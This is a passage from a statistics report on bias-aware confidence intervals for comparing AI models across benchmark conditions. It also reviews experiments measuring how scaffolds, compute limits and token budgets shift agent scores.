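estimate − (L + U)/2 ± cv((U − L)/(2 × SE)) × SE

Armstrong and Kolesár (2016) recommend the same recentring whenever the largest and smallest possible biases are not symmetric around zero. The table shows this recentring for four bias ranges.

| Bias in A's favour | Centre | Half of the range | Interval |
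|---|---|---|---|
| −3 to 3 | 5.0 | 3.0 | −0.5 to 10.5 |
| 0 to 3 | 3.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 to 7.5 |
| −1 to 3 | 4.0 | 2.0 | −0.5 to 8.5 |
| −3 to 0 | 6.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 to 10.5 |

The third row could describe a comparison of each model at its best, in which B scored at most 3 points below its best and A at most 1 point below. The lower end is the same in the first three rows because it depends almost entirely on how much the conditions could have favoured A. Ruling out a bias towards B shortens the interval but does not strengthen the case that A is better. If the scaffolds could only have favoured B, as in the last row, the interval easily excludes zero.

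### Claims that one model is no worse than another

Sometimes only one end of the interval matters. A company may want to replace B with A because A is cheaper, provided that A is no worse. The one-sided 95% interval has no upper end, and its lower end is

estimate − B − 1.645 × SE

In the running example this is 5.0 − 3.0 − 2.5 = −0.5, so the data show with 95% confidence that A is at most half a point worse than B, but not quite that A is at least as good. Here the bound only needs to limit how much the conditions favoured A. Giving up the upper end of the interval does not raise the lower end when the bound is 3 points, because the two-sided interval already uses the multiplier 1.645. If there were no bias, it would raise the lower end from 2.1 to 2.5.

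A half-point loss may not matter to the company. In a non-inferiority test, the analyst decides in advance on a margin, the largest acceptable loss, and claims that A is "no worse" if the lower end of the interval is above minus the margin. With a margin of 1 point, A passes. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) uses this approach to compare a candidate prediction model with an existing one when the candidate is simpler, cheaper or easier to interpret.

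Analysts differ in how strict they make this test. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), which compares AI decision methods, allows a 2.5% chance of a false claim instead of 5%. That replaces 1.645 with 1.96 and moves the lower end to −0.9, so A still passes, but narrowly. The report should state both the level it used and the margin.

*Confidence Is Not a Promise* also warns against treating an interval that includes zero as evidence that two methods are equally good. To show equivalence, an analyst must rule out important differences in both directions. Possible bias makes this difficult. Even if A and B had the same measured score, the evaluators in the running example could only rule out differences larger than 3.0 + 2.5 = 5.5 points. With unlimited tasks, they still could not show that the models differ by less than 3 points.

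### Adding several biases

Most comparisons have more than one nuisance condition. Suppose the scaffolds could have shifted the difference between A and B by at most 2 points, and unequal time limits by at most 1.5 points. If both biases could reach their maximum in favour of the same model, the total bound is the sum, 3.5 points. The interval is then 5.0 plus or minus 6.0, or −1.0 to 11.0.

Evaluators can show how much each condition contributes by widening the interval one bound at a time. *Pragmatic Deeply Debiased ML* suggests this approach for adding unobserved confounding to another source of bias. The scaffold bound alone gives an interval of 0.5 to 9.5. Moving each end out by another 1.5 points for the time limits gives −1.0 to 11.0, the same interval as summing the bounds first. The two methods give the same result here because the scaffold bound is already larger than the standard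 error. If that bound were much smaller, widening in steps would give a slightly longer interval.

A smaller total is possible if the evaluators are willing to assume that the biases cannot both be large. Armstrong and Kolesár's paper on approximate models describes a joint bound under which a larger error in one place is possible only if the errors elsewhere are smaller. Applied to this example, it requires

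(scaffold bias / 2)² + (time-limit bias / 1.5)² ≤ 1

Either bias can still reach its maximum, but only if the other is zero. The largest total bias is the square root of the sum of the squared bounds, √(2² + 1.5²) = 2.5 points, which occurs when the scaffolds contribute 1.6 points and the time limits 0.9. The interval becomes 0.03 to 9.97, which excludes zero, so whether A counts as better depends on how the evaluators combined the two bounds.

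The root of the sum of squares gives the typical size of the total when independent random errors are added. A bias bound has to cover the worst case, and even independent biases can be at their worst together. If each bias were equally likely to favour A or B by its full amount, independently of the other, both would favour the same model half of the time, and the total would then be 3.5 points. The biases may also share a cause. For example, a team that tuned the scaffold for A may have chosen a time limit that suited A as well. Evaluators should therefore add the bounds unless they can explain why a large bias from one condition would rule out a large bias from the other.

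The lower bounds and the upper bounds also add separately when a bias can only favour one model. If the scaffolds could have favoured either model by up to 2 points, and the time limits could only have helped A, by up to 1.5 points, the total bias in A's favour is between −2 and 3.5 points. Recentring then gives an interval from −1.0 to 9.5 points.

The breakdown value also extends to two biases. *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers* (2017) relaxes two assumptions at once and traces the boundary between the combinations that support a conclusion and those that do not. For the claim that A is better than B, the boundary under separate bounds is a straight line on which the two bounds add up to 2.5 points. Allowing 2 points for the scaffolds leaves 0.5 for the time limits. Under the joint bound, the boundary is a quarter circle, and allowing the same 2 points for the scaffolds leaves about 1.55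 for the time limits.

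## Using data from several test conditions to narrow the interval

When model A always runs in scaffold S and model B always runs in scaffold T, evaluators can only take the measured difference and allow for the full possible bias. If even a few runs use a different pairing, the results contain some evidence about the scaffolds, and weighting the results differently can shorten the interval. Armstrong and colleagues work out the best weights for any mixture of test conditions.

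### A comparison with some scaffolds swapped

Suppose the evaluators in the running example had picked 50 of the 500 tasks at random and, on those, run A in T and B in S. On the other 450 tasks, A solved 24 more than B, a lead of 5.3 points. On the 50 swapped tasks it solved one more, a lead of 2.0 points. As before, S adds γ points compared with T, and γ is between −3 and 3:

lead on the 450 tasks = β + γ + random error

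lead on the 50 swapped tasks = β − γ + random error

The short regression leaves out the scaffold and averages over all 500 tasks, which gives an estimate of 5.0 points. The scaffold contributes 0.9γ − 0.1γ = 0.8γ to that average, so the bias could be as large as 2.4 points. The standard error is 1.5, as before.

The long regression, which puts no limit on the scaffold's effect, gives the two leads equal weight so that γ cancels out. The estimate of 3.7 points is unbiased, but its standard error is 2.5 because half the weight is on only 50 tasks. Both regressions give intervals that extend about 4.9 points on either side of the estimate, and a compromise between them gives a narrower interval.

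### Finding the best weights

Theorem 2.1 in the paper by Armstrong and colleagues finds this compromise in four steps, none of which uses the scores.

The first step is a regression that predicts which model made each run from the conditions of the run. Let w be ½ for A's runs and −½ for B's, and let z be ½ for runs in S and −½ for runs in T. (Both then average zero on every task, which takes care of the task effects.) In an ordinary regression of w on z, the slope π is 0.8, because the scaffold nearly always gives the model away. The theorem uses a penalized regression, which limits the size of the slope:

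choose π to minimize Σ(wᵢ − zᵢπ)², subject to Pen(π) ≤ t

Pen is a norm, or measure of overall size. The analyst also uses it to limit the nuisance effects by requiring Pen(γ) ≤ C, where C is the coefficient bound. With one condition, Pen is the absolute value and C is 3 points. The setting t is chosen in the last step.

The second step takes the residuals rᵢ = wᵢ − zᵢπ, the part of the model indicator that the conditions fail to predict, and uses them to weight the scores:

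estimate = Σ aᵢ × scoreᵢ, where aᵢ = rᵢ / Σ rⱼwⱼ

If the slope is 0.6, the residual for A's run is 0.2 on an ordinary task and 0.8 on a swapped one, and B's residuals are the negatives of these. Each swapped task therefore counts four times as much as an ordinary one. The swapped tasks should count more because they are the only ones in which A ran without scaffold S, which may help or hinder it.

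The third step calculates the worst-case bias and the standard error:

worst-case bias = C × Σ aᵢzᵢπ / Pen(π)

SE = σ × √Σaᵢ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the error in a single run, about 23.6 points in this example. With a slope of 0.6, the sum in the first formula is 0.38, so the worst-case bias is 1.2 points. The standard error is 1.8.

The last step is to put the worst-case bias and the SE into the half-width formula, cv(worst-case bias/SE) × SE, and repeat the calculation for different values of t to find the shortest interval. In this example, a slope of about 0.6 gives the shortest interval.

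| Slope | Weight of a swapped task | Estimate | Worst-case bias | SE | Half-width | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (short regression) | 1 | 5.0 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 4.9 | 0.1 to 9.9 |
| 0.6 (best) | 4 | 4.3 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 4.2 | 0.1 to 8.5 |
| 0.8 (long regression) | 9 | 3.7 | 0 | 2.5 | 4.9 | −1.2 to 8.5 |

The short and long regressions are the two extremes. Setting t to zero forces the slope to zero and gives the short regression, which has the smallest standard error. A large t removes the limit on the slope and gives the long regression, which has no bias. When no tasks are swapped, every permitted slope below 1 leads to the same weights, and the method gives the interval from the previous section, plus or minus 5.5 points. Swapping 50 tasks therefore shortens the interval by about a quarter without additional runs.

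Swapping 250 tasks would have been much better, because the scaffold's effect would then cancel out of the plain average and the interval would be 2.9 points either way. This works even if S helps one model more than the other. In that case, β is the average of A's leads in the two scaffolds, and γ is the average of S's effects on A and on B. Evaluators should balance the conditions if they can still choose which runs to make, and use the penalized regression if their results are already unbalanced.

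### How good the weights are

Among estimates that are weighted sums of the scores, these weights give the smallest possible variance for a given worst-case bias. Armstrong and colleagues show that even among more complicated methods, any with a smaller worst-case bias has a larger worst-case variance. They also show that no method can have a worst-case mean squared error (the average of the squared total error) less than 0.8 times that of the best weighted sum, which is therefore at least 80% efficient by this measure. For the length of 95% intervals, the minimum efficiency is the 71.7% given earlier. Both guarantees assume normal errors of known variance, and Armstrong and colleagues report that the efficiency in a given application is usually well above these minimums.

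The weights that give the shortest interval differ slightly from those that give the smallest mean squared error, so the paper's algorithm uses the first set for the interval and the second for the estimate. In the swapped example, the estimate of A's lead is 4.2 points, while the interval is centred on 4.3.

### Bounding several conditions at once

With more than one nuisance condition, the analyst has to decide how the limit applies to them together. The worst-case bias depends on each condition's imbalance, Σaᵢzᵢ, which measures how unevenly the condition is spread between the models. For a condition that is either present or absent, the imbalance is the weighted share of A's runs with the condition minus the weighted share of B's.

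The table compares three kinds of limit. The last column applies them to the earlier example, where the scaffolds could shift the difference by at most 2 points and the time limits by at most 1.5, and both conditions were completely confounded with the model.

| Limit | What it requires | Worst-case bias | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | Each effect stays within its own bound | Sum of bound × imbalance | 3.5 |
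| ℓ2 | The squares of effect/bound add up to at most 1 | Square root of the sum of (bound × imbalance)² | 2.5 |
| ℓ1 | The sizes of effect/bound add up to at most 1 | Largest bound × imbalance | 2.0 |

The ℓ1 limit caps the sum of the absolute effects across conditions, so if the scaffolds' effect reaches the cap, the time limits can have no effect. This shortens the interval, but the limit needs a justification, as does the ℓ2 limit (the joint bound from the previous section). The theorem covers all three limits, and any other that treats positive and negative effects alike and allows the average of any two cases it allows.

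Armstrong and colleagues focus on two versions of the bound. For the ℓ1 bound, they rescale every condition to have a standard deviation of 1 and limit the sum of the absolute effects. They call this sum the total effect because it is the most the outcome could change if every condition moved by up to one standard deviation. Their main ℓ2 bound limits the partial R², the share of the remaining variance in the scores that the conditions explain after the analyst accounts for the models and tasks.

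Both versions need some care in evaluations, because rescaling by the standard deviation makes the same effect count for less when its condition is rare. A condition present in half of the runs has a standard deviation of 0.5, so an effect of 6 points uses 3 points of the ℓ1 budget. If the condition is present in only 2% of runs, the same effect uses about 0.8 points. Evaluators who state their bounds in percentage points should instead divide each effect by its own bound, as in the table.

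The ℓ1 bound also depends on which scaffold is the reference. Suppose scaffolds U and V each add 3 points compared with T. With T as the reference, the effects are 3 for U and 3 for V, and their absolute values sum to 6. With U as the reference, the effects are 0 for V and −3 for T, and their absolute values sum to 3. The partial R² does not change with the reference.

### Why a partial R² bound helps little in large samples

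For the partial R² bound, the best estimate is simply a mixture of the short and long regressions:

estimate = λ × short + (1 − λ) × long

worst-case bias = λ × SE_short × √( n × R̄² × R_w² / (1 − R̄²) )

SE = SE_short × √( 1 + (1 − λ)² × R_w² / (1 − R_w²) )

R̄² is the bound on the partial R², and R_w² is the share of the variation in the model indicator that the nuisance conditions explain. n is the number of results, and SE_short is the standard error of the short regression.

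Suppose n = 400, as with two models on 200 shared tasks, and the short regression gives a standard error of 2 points. Suppose also that R_w² is 0.9, roughly what the evaluators would get if they swapped the scaffolds on only five of the 200 tasks, and that the conditions explain at most 2% of the remaining variance. The worst-case bias is then 5.4λ points.

| Weight on short regression, λ | Worst-case bias | SE | Half-width |
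|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (long regression) | 0 | 6.3 | 12.4 |
| 0.25 | 1.4 | 4.9 | 10.0 |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 3.6 | 8.7 |
| 0.78 (best) | 4.2 | 2.4 | 8.2 |
| 1 (short regression) | 5.4 | 2.0 | 8.7 |

The best mixture gives an interval 34% shorter than the long regression's, but only 6% shorter than the short regression's after allowing for its worst-case bias. Most of the gain comes from using the bound, and little from the exact choice of weights.

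A limit of 2% is not strict, because individual results are so noisy that a scaffold could add 5.7 points in this example and still explain only 2% of the remaining variance. Collecting more data shrinks the standard errors but not the 5.7 points. With 4,000 results and everything else the same, the data limit the scaffold's possible effect more tightly than the bound does. The long regression then has a half-width of 3.9 points and the short regression 6.5. The best mixture puts only 0.12 of its weight on the short regression and has a half-width of 3.7 points, 5% less than the long regression's.

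Armstrong and colleagues make the same point with a case where the bound could help a lot. The conditions explain 96% of the variation in the variable of interest, so the long regression's standard error is five times the short regression's. Even so, a partial R² bound of 0.05 shortens the long-regression interval by 20% only if n is at most about 980. With a bound of 0.01, the limit is about 5,100.

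The ℓ1 bound can remain useful in larger samples when there are many conditions. Under an ℓ2 bound, many small imbalances can add up to a large worst-case bias, whereas under an ℓ1 bound the worst-case bias depends only on the largest imbalance, which the penalized regression can often keep small. Armstrong and colleagues prove that even with more conditions than results, the interval's width can keep shrinking towards zero as n grows under a fixed ℓ1 bound, but not under a fixed partial R² bound. The ℓ1 result requires that the conditions leave a good part of the model indicator unexplained. If A always ran in its own scaffold, the scaffold has an imbalance of 1 whatever the weights, and neither norm can reduce the bias from it.

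### A competing interval based on the same bound

Li and Müller (2021), in *Linear regression with many controls of limited explanatory power*, use the same kind of ℓ2 bound but construct the interval differently. They use the short and long estimates together to test each candidate value of β. The test compares how well that value fits the two estimates with how well the best-fitting value does, allowing any bias within the bound in both cases. The interval contains every value the test does not reject.

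The interval's length depends on the results. If the short and long estimates differ by about as much as the bound allows, the bias is probably close to its limit, and the interval can be narrower. If the difference is well within a loose bound, the method essentially returns the long-regression interval, but with a multiplier of up to about 2.05 instead of 1.96. In one of Li and Müller's calculations, the conditions explained 98% of the variation in the variable of interest. With a moderately loose bound, their interval averaged 59% to 72% of the length of the long-regression interval, depending on the true bias. With a bound three times as loose, the range was 61% to 103%.

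Li and Müller argue that their interval is never much worse than the fixed-length interval and can be much shorter. Armstrong and colleagues reply that Li and Müller's interval can also be longer than the long-regression interval, while the fixed-length interval cannot be when the error variance is the same for every result. In Armstrong and colleagues' simulations, the fixed-length interval and Li and Müller's had similar average lengths. The fixed-length interval is useful for planning an evaluation because evaluators can calculate its length from the list of planned runs and a guess at the error variance.

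### How the methods performed on simulated and real data

Armstrong and colleagues tested the ℓ1 method on 192 simulated designs with 500 or 1,000 results each. Every design had five baseline controls and between 100 and 800 additional ones, of which 10, 20 or 100 affected the outcome. The method assumed that the total effect of the additional controls was no larger than the estimated total effect of the baseline controls, which was true in half of the designs.

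They compared it with the long regression and with the double lasso, a popular method that searches the data for the controls that seem to matter and includes only those. The double lasso makes no allowance for bias, on the grounds that the bias becomes negligible in large samples if only a few controls matter. Each row of the table gives the lowest coverage of 95% intervals among its 48 designs.

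| True total effect, as a multiple of the assumed limit | ℓ1 bias-aware | Double lasso | Long regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 93.5% | 90.2% | 92.7% |
| 1 | 92.7% | 31.7% | 93.5% |
| 1.4 | 90.2% | 7.7% | 92.7% |
| 2 | 82.3% | 1.5% | 93.4% |

Each coverage figure comes from 1,000 simulated data sets, so chance would put the lowest of 48 figures at about 93.5%. The bias-aware interval's lowest coverage was nearly that high when its assumption was true, and its coverage fell gradually as the assumption became more wrong. The double lasso had its lowest coverage when 100 controls mattered. When only 10 mattered, its coverage never fell below 87.9%. Li and Müller found a similar problem in their simulations, where the double lasso's coverage fell as low as 3% while their interval, given the correct bound, stayed at 94% or above.

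The long regression's intervals also maintained their coverage, so the advantage of a bias-aware interval is that it can be shorter. With four additional controls for every five results, the ℓ1 intervals were about half as long as the long regression's. With one additional control for every five results, they were only 4% to 9% shorter. The partial R² bound typically shortened the interval by less than 10% unless the true partial R² was below about 3%, even though the simulation gave the method the exact value.

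Armstrong and colleagues also reanalysed two published studies. The first estimated how much right heart catheterization, in which doctors thread a tube into the heart to monitor critically ill patients, changes the risk of death within 30 days. It had 5,735 patients and 72 baseline controls. Armstrong and colleagues added 4,078 squares, cubes and combinations of these controls. The second study used data on 496 lottery players to estimate how much earnings fall for each extra dollar of yearly winnings. For this one, they added 25 controls that allowed the effect to differ between groups of people. They used a partial R² bound of 0.05 in both reanalyses.

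| Method | Rise in deaths (percentage points) | Fall in earnings per dollar won (cents) |
|---|---|---|
| Short regression, no allowance for bias | 6.4 (3.9 to 8.9) | 5.2 (3.1 to 7.4) |
| Long regression | 4.8 (0.3 to 9.4) | 4.9 (−1.7 to 11.6) |
| ℓ1 bound | 4.1 (0.5 to 7.7) | 6.0 (2.2 to 9.8) |
| Partial R² bound | 4.8 (0.3 to 9.4) | 5.0 (−1.0 to 11.0) |
| Li and Müller | 4.8 (0.3 to 9.4) | 5.0 (−1.6 to 11.7) |
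| Double lasso | 5.6 (3.0 to 8.3) | 5.6 (3.1 to 8.0) |

In the heart study, the ℓ1 bound shortened the long-regression interval by 22%, while the partial R² bound made almost no difference, as the theory predicts for a sample of that size. The catheter still appears to increase deaths, but probably by about two percentage points less than the short-regression estimate.

The lottery study is more like a typical evaluation, because it has a few hundred results and the doubt is about whether one effect applies to everyone. The long regression was inconclusive, but adding the ℓ1 bound gave a clear result, which holds until the additional controls have 2.6 times the total effect of the baseline ones. When Li and Müller analyzed the same data with a partial R² bound, the effect stopped being significant once the additional controls could explain 1.8% of the remaining variance. These two breakdown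 values measure different things, so a reader who saw only one could get a very different impression of how fragile the finding is depending on which one it was.

### What carries over to benchmark data

The worst-case bias depends only on the bound and on which models ran under which conditions, so evaluators calculate it the same way for pass-or-fail scores as for normally distributed ones. The efficiency guarantees do not carry over exactly to pass-or-fail scores, because evaluators must estimate the error variance. Coverage then becomes approximate and also requires that no single run have too much weight.

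The rule that Armstrong and colleagues used to set the ℓ1 bound doesn't carry over to evaluations. It limits the total effect of the additional controls to that of the baseline controls. In an evaluation, the baseline controls are the tasks, and there may be hundreds of them with effects of tens of points each, so the bound would be too large to rule anything out. Until evaluators have another way to set the bound, the good coverage in the simulations is weak evidence about coverage in evaluations.

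Leaderboards also contain less information about scaffolds than their size suggests. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) in effect fits a long regression to part of the SWE-bench leaderboard, on which coding agents fix real software bugs. The fit covers 20 combinations of 10 scaffolds and 7 models and explains 98.9% of the variation in their scores. But a close fit is unsurprising, because an additive model of that size has 16 free parameters to match 20 scores. When developers resubmitted the same scaffold and model later, the scores typically differed by 5.4 points. For estimating scaffold effects, such a leaderboard is closer to a sample of 20 than to one of 10,000 task results. That is far too small for the long regression to be precise, and this is when a defensible bound would help most.

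The regression also assumes that the difference between two models is the same under all conditions, which Starace's results on GAIA contradict. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), which studied how agents reproduced published research, provides more evidence against this assumption. When only the scaffold changed, the rate at which Claude Opus 4.5 used vision to read results rose from 3% to 62%. The paper concludes that the effects of models and scaffolds cannot be cleanly separated.

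If the difference does vary, the method estimates a weighted average of the differences across conditions. Armstrong and colleagues show that the worst-case bias for this average is the same as before. But some of the weights can be negative, and a larger lead under a condition with a negative weight would lower the estimate. Evaluators can check for negative weights by looking at the residuals from the first step. If none of A's runs has a negative residual, none of the weights is negative.

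Evaluators who want the difference in one particular scaffold can instead bound the interaction, which is how much A's lead over B changes between scaffolds. Suppose A and B shared scaffold S on 100 tasks and scaffold T on 400 others, and a company plans to use S. The results in S alone give an interval of 6.5 points either way. If A's lead differs by at most 4 points between the scaffolds, pooling all 500 tasks narrows this to 5.7 points, and choosing the best weights for the two scaffolds' results narrows it to 5.1. According to Armstrong and colleagues, *Factorial Designs, Model Selection, and (Incorrect) Inference in Randomized Experiments* (Muralidharan, Romero and Wüthrich, 2025) uses the method this way for experiments that test several treatments at once. Of 27 such experiments in leading economics journals, 19 had assumed no interactions.

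Sometimes evaluators know the direction of an effect, for example that a longer time limit cannot lower scores. If they can also bound its size, recentring works as it did for a single difference. For an effect between 0 and 4 points, they subtract 2 points from every score obtained with the longer limit and use a bound of 2. If they know only the direction, they have no upper bound on the effect, so the theorem does not apply. *Short and Simple Confidence Intervals* (2021) covers that case. Its method starts from the long regression and, in a reanalysis of a field experiment, shortened some intervals by up to 36%.

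All of this assumes that someone recorded the conditions. Armstrong, Weidner and Zeleneev (2022), in *Robust Estimation and Inference in Panels with Interactive Fixed Effects*, extend bias-aware intervals to tables with unrecorded influences, such as records of the same people over many years, provided that a small number of hidden patterns can describe those influences. The extension could not correct a comparison of two models in a similar table of models and tasks, because "higher on every task for model A" is itself one such pattern, and a hidden advantage for A would look exactly like greater ability. It could only help to estimate the effect of something that varies within each model's results, such as a time limit that changes from task to task.

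## How much scores move when only the test conditions change

Evaluators can measure a nuisance effect directly by running the same model on the same tasks twice with one condition changed. In 2026 several teams published such experiments on computing resources, scaffolds, token budgets and answer formats. They mostly report how far each model's score moved. A comparison between two models also depends on whether both scores moved by the same amount.

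### Shared shifts and shifts that differ between models

If switching from condition Q to condition P raises model A's score by a points and model B's by b points, A's lead over B grows by a − b, which is the interaction δ from the earlier equation. When the estimand is A's lead over B averaged across the two conditions, running both models in P gives a bias of half the interaction, (a − b)/2, while running A in P and B in Q gives a bias of (a + b)/2. For example, if P raises A's score by 4 points and lowers B's by 4, running both models in P gives a bias of 4 points, and running only A in P gives no bias. When the estimand is A's lead in Q, running both models in P gives a bias of the full a − b.

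With more than two models, the average shift in score estimates the part of the shift that the models share. The part that differs between models determines how much their leads change. Here, the "typical change in a lead" means the root mean square of the changes across all pairs of models, which equals √2 times the standard deviation of the models' shifts. Most of the papers give enough detail to calculate it. Sampling noise inflates it somewhat, because leads would change a little even if the condition had no effect.

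### Computing resources

Coding agents usually work in a container, an isolated environment with its own share of a computer's memory and processing power. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, comes with recommended amounts of both for each task. Evaluators can enforce these recommendations strictly or loosely.

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) reports that when the company's engineers strictly enforced containers' resource limits, as many as 6% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors, and the scores did not match the official leaderboard. Anthropic's system killed a container as soon as it exceeded its limit, whereas the leaderboard's provider tolerated brief excesses.

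The engineers then ran one Claude model in one scaffold under six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no limit. The model scored 6 points higher with no limit than with strict enforcement (p < 0.01). Raising the limit to three times the recommended resources mostly prevented crashes. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score did not change by more than chance would explain (p = 0.40), because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, errors fell by only another 1.6 points, while the score rose by almost 4 points. The agent could now use approaches that need a lot of memory, such as installing large packages or running heavy test suites.

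The effect is smaller on SWE-bench, where tasks need fewer resources. Across 227 problems with ten attempts at each, five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points.

Resource limits probably affect some models more than others. One Terminal-Bench task involves fitting a statistical model to data. Some models begin by installing a standard set of data-science packages, which can exhaust a tight memory limit before they write any code. Others write the calculation from scratch and stay within the limit. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with other Claude models, more resources helped all of them, but by different amounts. Anthropic did not publish those amounts and had not rigorously tested other developers' models, so we can't tell from the experiment how much one model's lead over another would change. The experiment does suggest that a comparison could be off by about 6 points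 if one model ran with strict limits and the other with none.

In May 2026, the benchmark's maintainers released version 2.1, which repaired 28 of the 89 tasks (Terminal-Bench, 2026). Eight of these had too few resources for at least one valid approach to finish reliably. Another nine depended on outside software or websites that had changed, and some had instructions that did not match their tests. Most of the agent and model combinations they retested scored higher after the repairs. Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code scaffold gained the most, 12.1%, so its position relative to the others changed too. This gain does not isolate the effect of resources, because the maintainers repaired several kinds of fault at once.

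Terminal-Bench 4.0 later applied Anthropic's method to the whole benchmark. The team ran the tasks with plenty of spare resources and chose limits that did not affect the scores. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit, which leading models rarely or never reach. But Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes ran out of time or exceeded its maximum output length on its leaderboard run. It used 21.6 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. The team had not switched on a setting that allows longer outputs, which might have helped. Even a generous limit can therefore hold back one model without affecting the rest.

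### Scaffolds on GAIA

Starace registered his hypotheses and analysis plan for the GAIA experiment before collecting data. Besides the 86 harder questions, the five models answered 53 easier ones. The table shows how each model's percentage of correct answers on the harder questions changed between scaffolds, again excluding attempts spoiled by the software fault.

| Model | From ReAct to planner-actor-rater | From planner-actor-rater to planner-then-executor |
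|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +27.9 | −1.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +22.1 | −3.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +19.3 | −26.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +5.8 | +10.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | +1.5 | +4.3 |
| Average | +15.3 | −3.2 |
| Typical change in a lead | 15.8 | 19.8 |

Moving from ReAct to planner-actor-rater raised every score, by 15.3 points on average, but some models gained much more than others. Opus was 20.6 points behind GPT-5.5 when both ran in ReAct and 5.8 points ahead in planner-actor-rater, a change of 26.4 points. If the errors in the two models' gains are independent, the margin of error for this change is about 10 points, so chance cannot explain it. The typical change in a lead, 15.8 points in the table, is also mostly real. Noise alone would produce about 5 points, and removing it lowers the typical change only to about 15.

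These changes also include the effect of ReAct's different tools, a web browser in place of web search and a text editor.

The last column compares two scaffolds with identical tools. The average shift was −3.2 points, but Haiku lost 26.2 points and Gemini gained 10.8. Gemini's lead over Haiku grew from 24.5 points to 61.5. Among the three strongest models, the gap between Opus and Gemini changed the most, by 12.1 points.

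Starace had predicted that scaffolds would matter less for more capable models. Among Anthropic's models, the gap between the best and worst scaffold on the easier questions shrank from 25.0 points for Haiku to 13.4 for Sonnet and 2.9 for Opus. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26.2, 22.1 and 27.9 points, respectively. One explanation is that Opus already answers more than 80% of the easier questions correctly, so a better scaffold can add little. Another is that a poor scaffold wastes more of a strong model's ability when the task is hard. The data are consistent with both explanations. On the easier questions, Opus scored 1.9 points above GPT-5.5 in one scaffold and 3.6 and 1.3 points below it in the other two, and chance could explain those differences.

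The best-to-worst gap is the difference between the highest and lowest of three noisy scores, so it can never be negative, and it overstates the effect of scaffolds when that effect is small. GPT-5.5's gap on the harder questions is 5.8 points, with an interval that excludes zero, and Starace counts this as a borderline case of a real effect. However, when that model's three scaffolds are compared directly in pairs, all three intervals include zero.

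Missing runs are a bigger problem. Of 6,255 planned attempts, 348 never finished properly, all of them by Anthropic's models. The fault on Anthropic's servers caused 314 of these. Leaving them out assumes that they would have succeeded about as often as the rest, which may be wrong because the fault occurred only when a model tried to fetch certain web pages. It spoiled 43 of Opus's 258 attempts at the harder questions in planner-actor-rater. Counting all 43 as failures puts Opus 8.1 points behind GPT-5.5 in that scaffold, and counting them all as successes puts it 8.5 points ahead. Even 8.1 points behind, Opus is far closer to GPT-5.5 than it was in ReAct.

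Starace also departed from his plan by switching off the models' reasoning mode to save money. Every run used this setting, so it does not confound the comparison of scaffolds, but the effects might differ with reasoning on.

### A small comparison on τ-bench

Zhang and colleagues ran a similar experiment on τ-bench, in which an agent handles requests from a simulated user. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o in the benchmark's four scaffolds. Changing only the scaffold moved a model's score by up to 26.7 points. GPT-4o tied with Sonnet in one scaffold and came last in another, so the difference between them changed by at least one task, or 6.7 points.

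These numbers are much weaker evidence than Starace's. Each score comes from a single attempt at 15 tasks, so a 26.7-point difference is only four tasks. Even if those were the only four results that changed, a sign test, which compares how many results changed in each direction, would give a p-value of 0.125. Zhang and colleagues found no significant differences and describe the noise as about as large as the effects. Haiku also played the simulated user in every run, including the runs that tested Haiku.

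By one calculation, the choice of scaffold accounted for 2.9% of the variation in results and the choice of model for 0.8%. Most of the rest came from differences between tasks. The comparison used too few tasks to show much about the size of the scaffolds' effect, but it is a reason to test scaffolds on τ-bench more thoroughly.

### Token budgets and repeated attempts

Evaluators usually limit how many tokens an agent may use on a task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) raised these limits to see how much more the models could do. The study comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Its main experiment used three generations of models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4), all in the same simple scaffold.

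Each model had ten runs at every task. In five of them, it learned after each answer whether that answer was correct, and in the other five it did not. It could submit up to 999 answers per run, and on most benchmarks a run counted as a success if any answer was correct. When the record of a run became too long, the model replaced the earlier parts with a summary.

The table shows the average gain, in points, from raising the limit above what published evaluations typically use. For benchmarks with a range of typical limits, the gain is measured from the highest. The last column uses the runs without feedback, which are closer to an ordinary evaluation.

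| Benchmark | Typical limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Gain without feedback | Gain with feedback | Typical change in a lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 8.3 | 15.5 | 10.6 |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.4 | 11.9 | 18.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
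| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

For the last three benchmarks, the typical limit hardly affects scores or leads. On Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath, giving every model the same larger budget would typically change the difference between two models by more than 10 points. The FrontierMath figure is rough because the study used only 12 of its problems, each worth 8.3 points. The gain on Terminal-Bench is small partly because the comparison starts at 7.3 million tokens, which is already a generous limit. Scores for all six models were still rising at 10 million.

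Newer models generally reached higher scores at large budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, stopped improving early as the budget grew, while the later ones mostly kept improving. A tight limit on that benchmark can therefore understate the newer models' lead, even though the limit is the same for every model. McFadyen and colleagues also examined which tasks each model could solve in at least two runs. Newer models met this standard on more tasks in all six benchmarks analyzed, including a set of cybersecurity challenges. On four of the six, they also used fewer tokens on the tasks they could solve.

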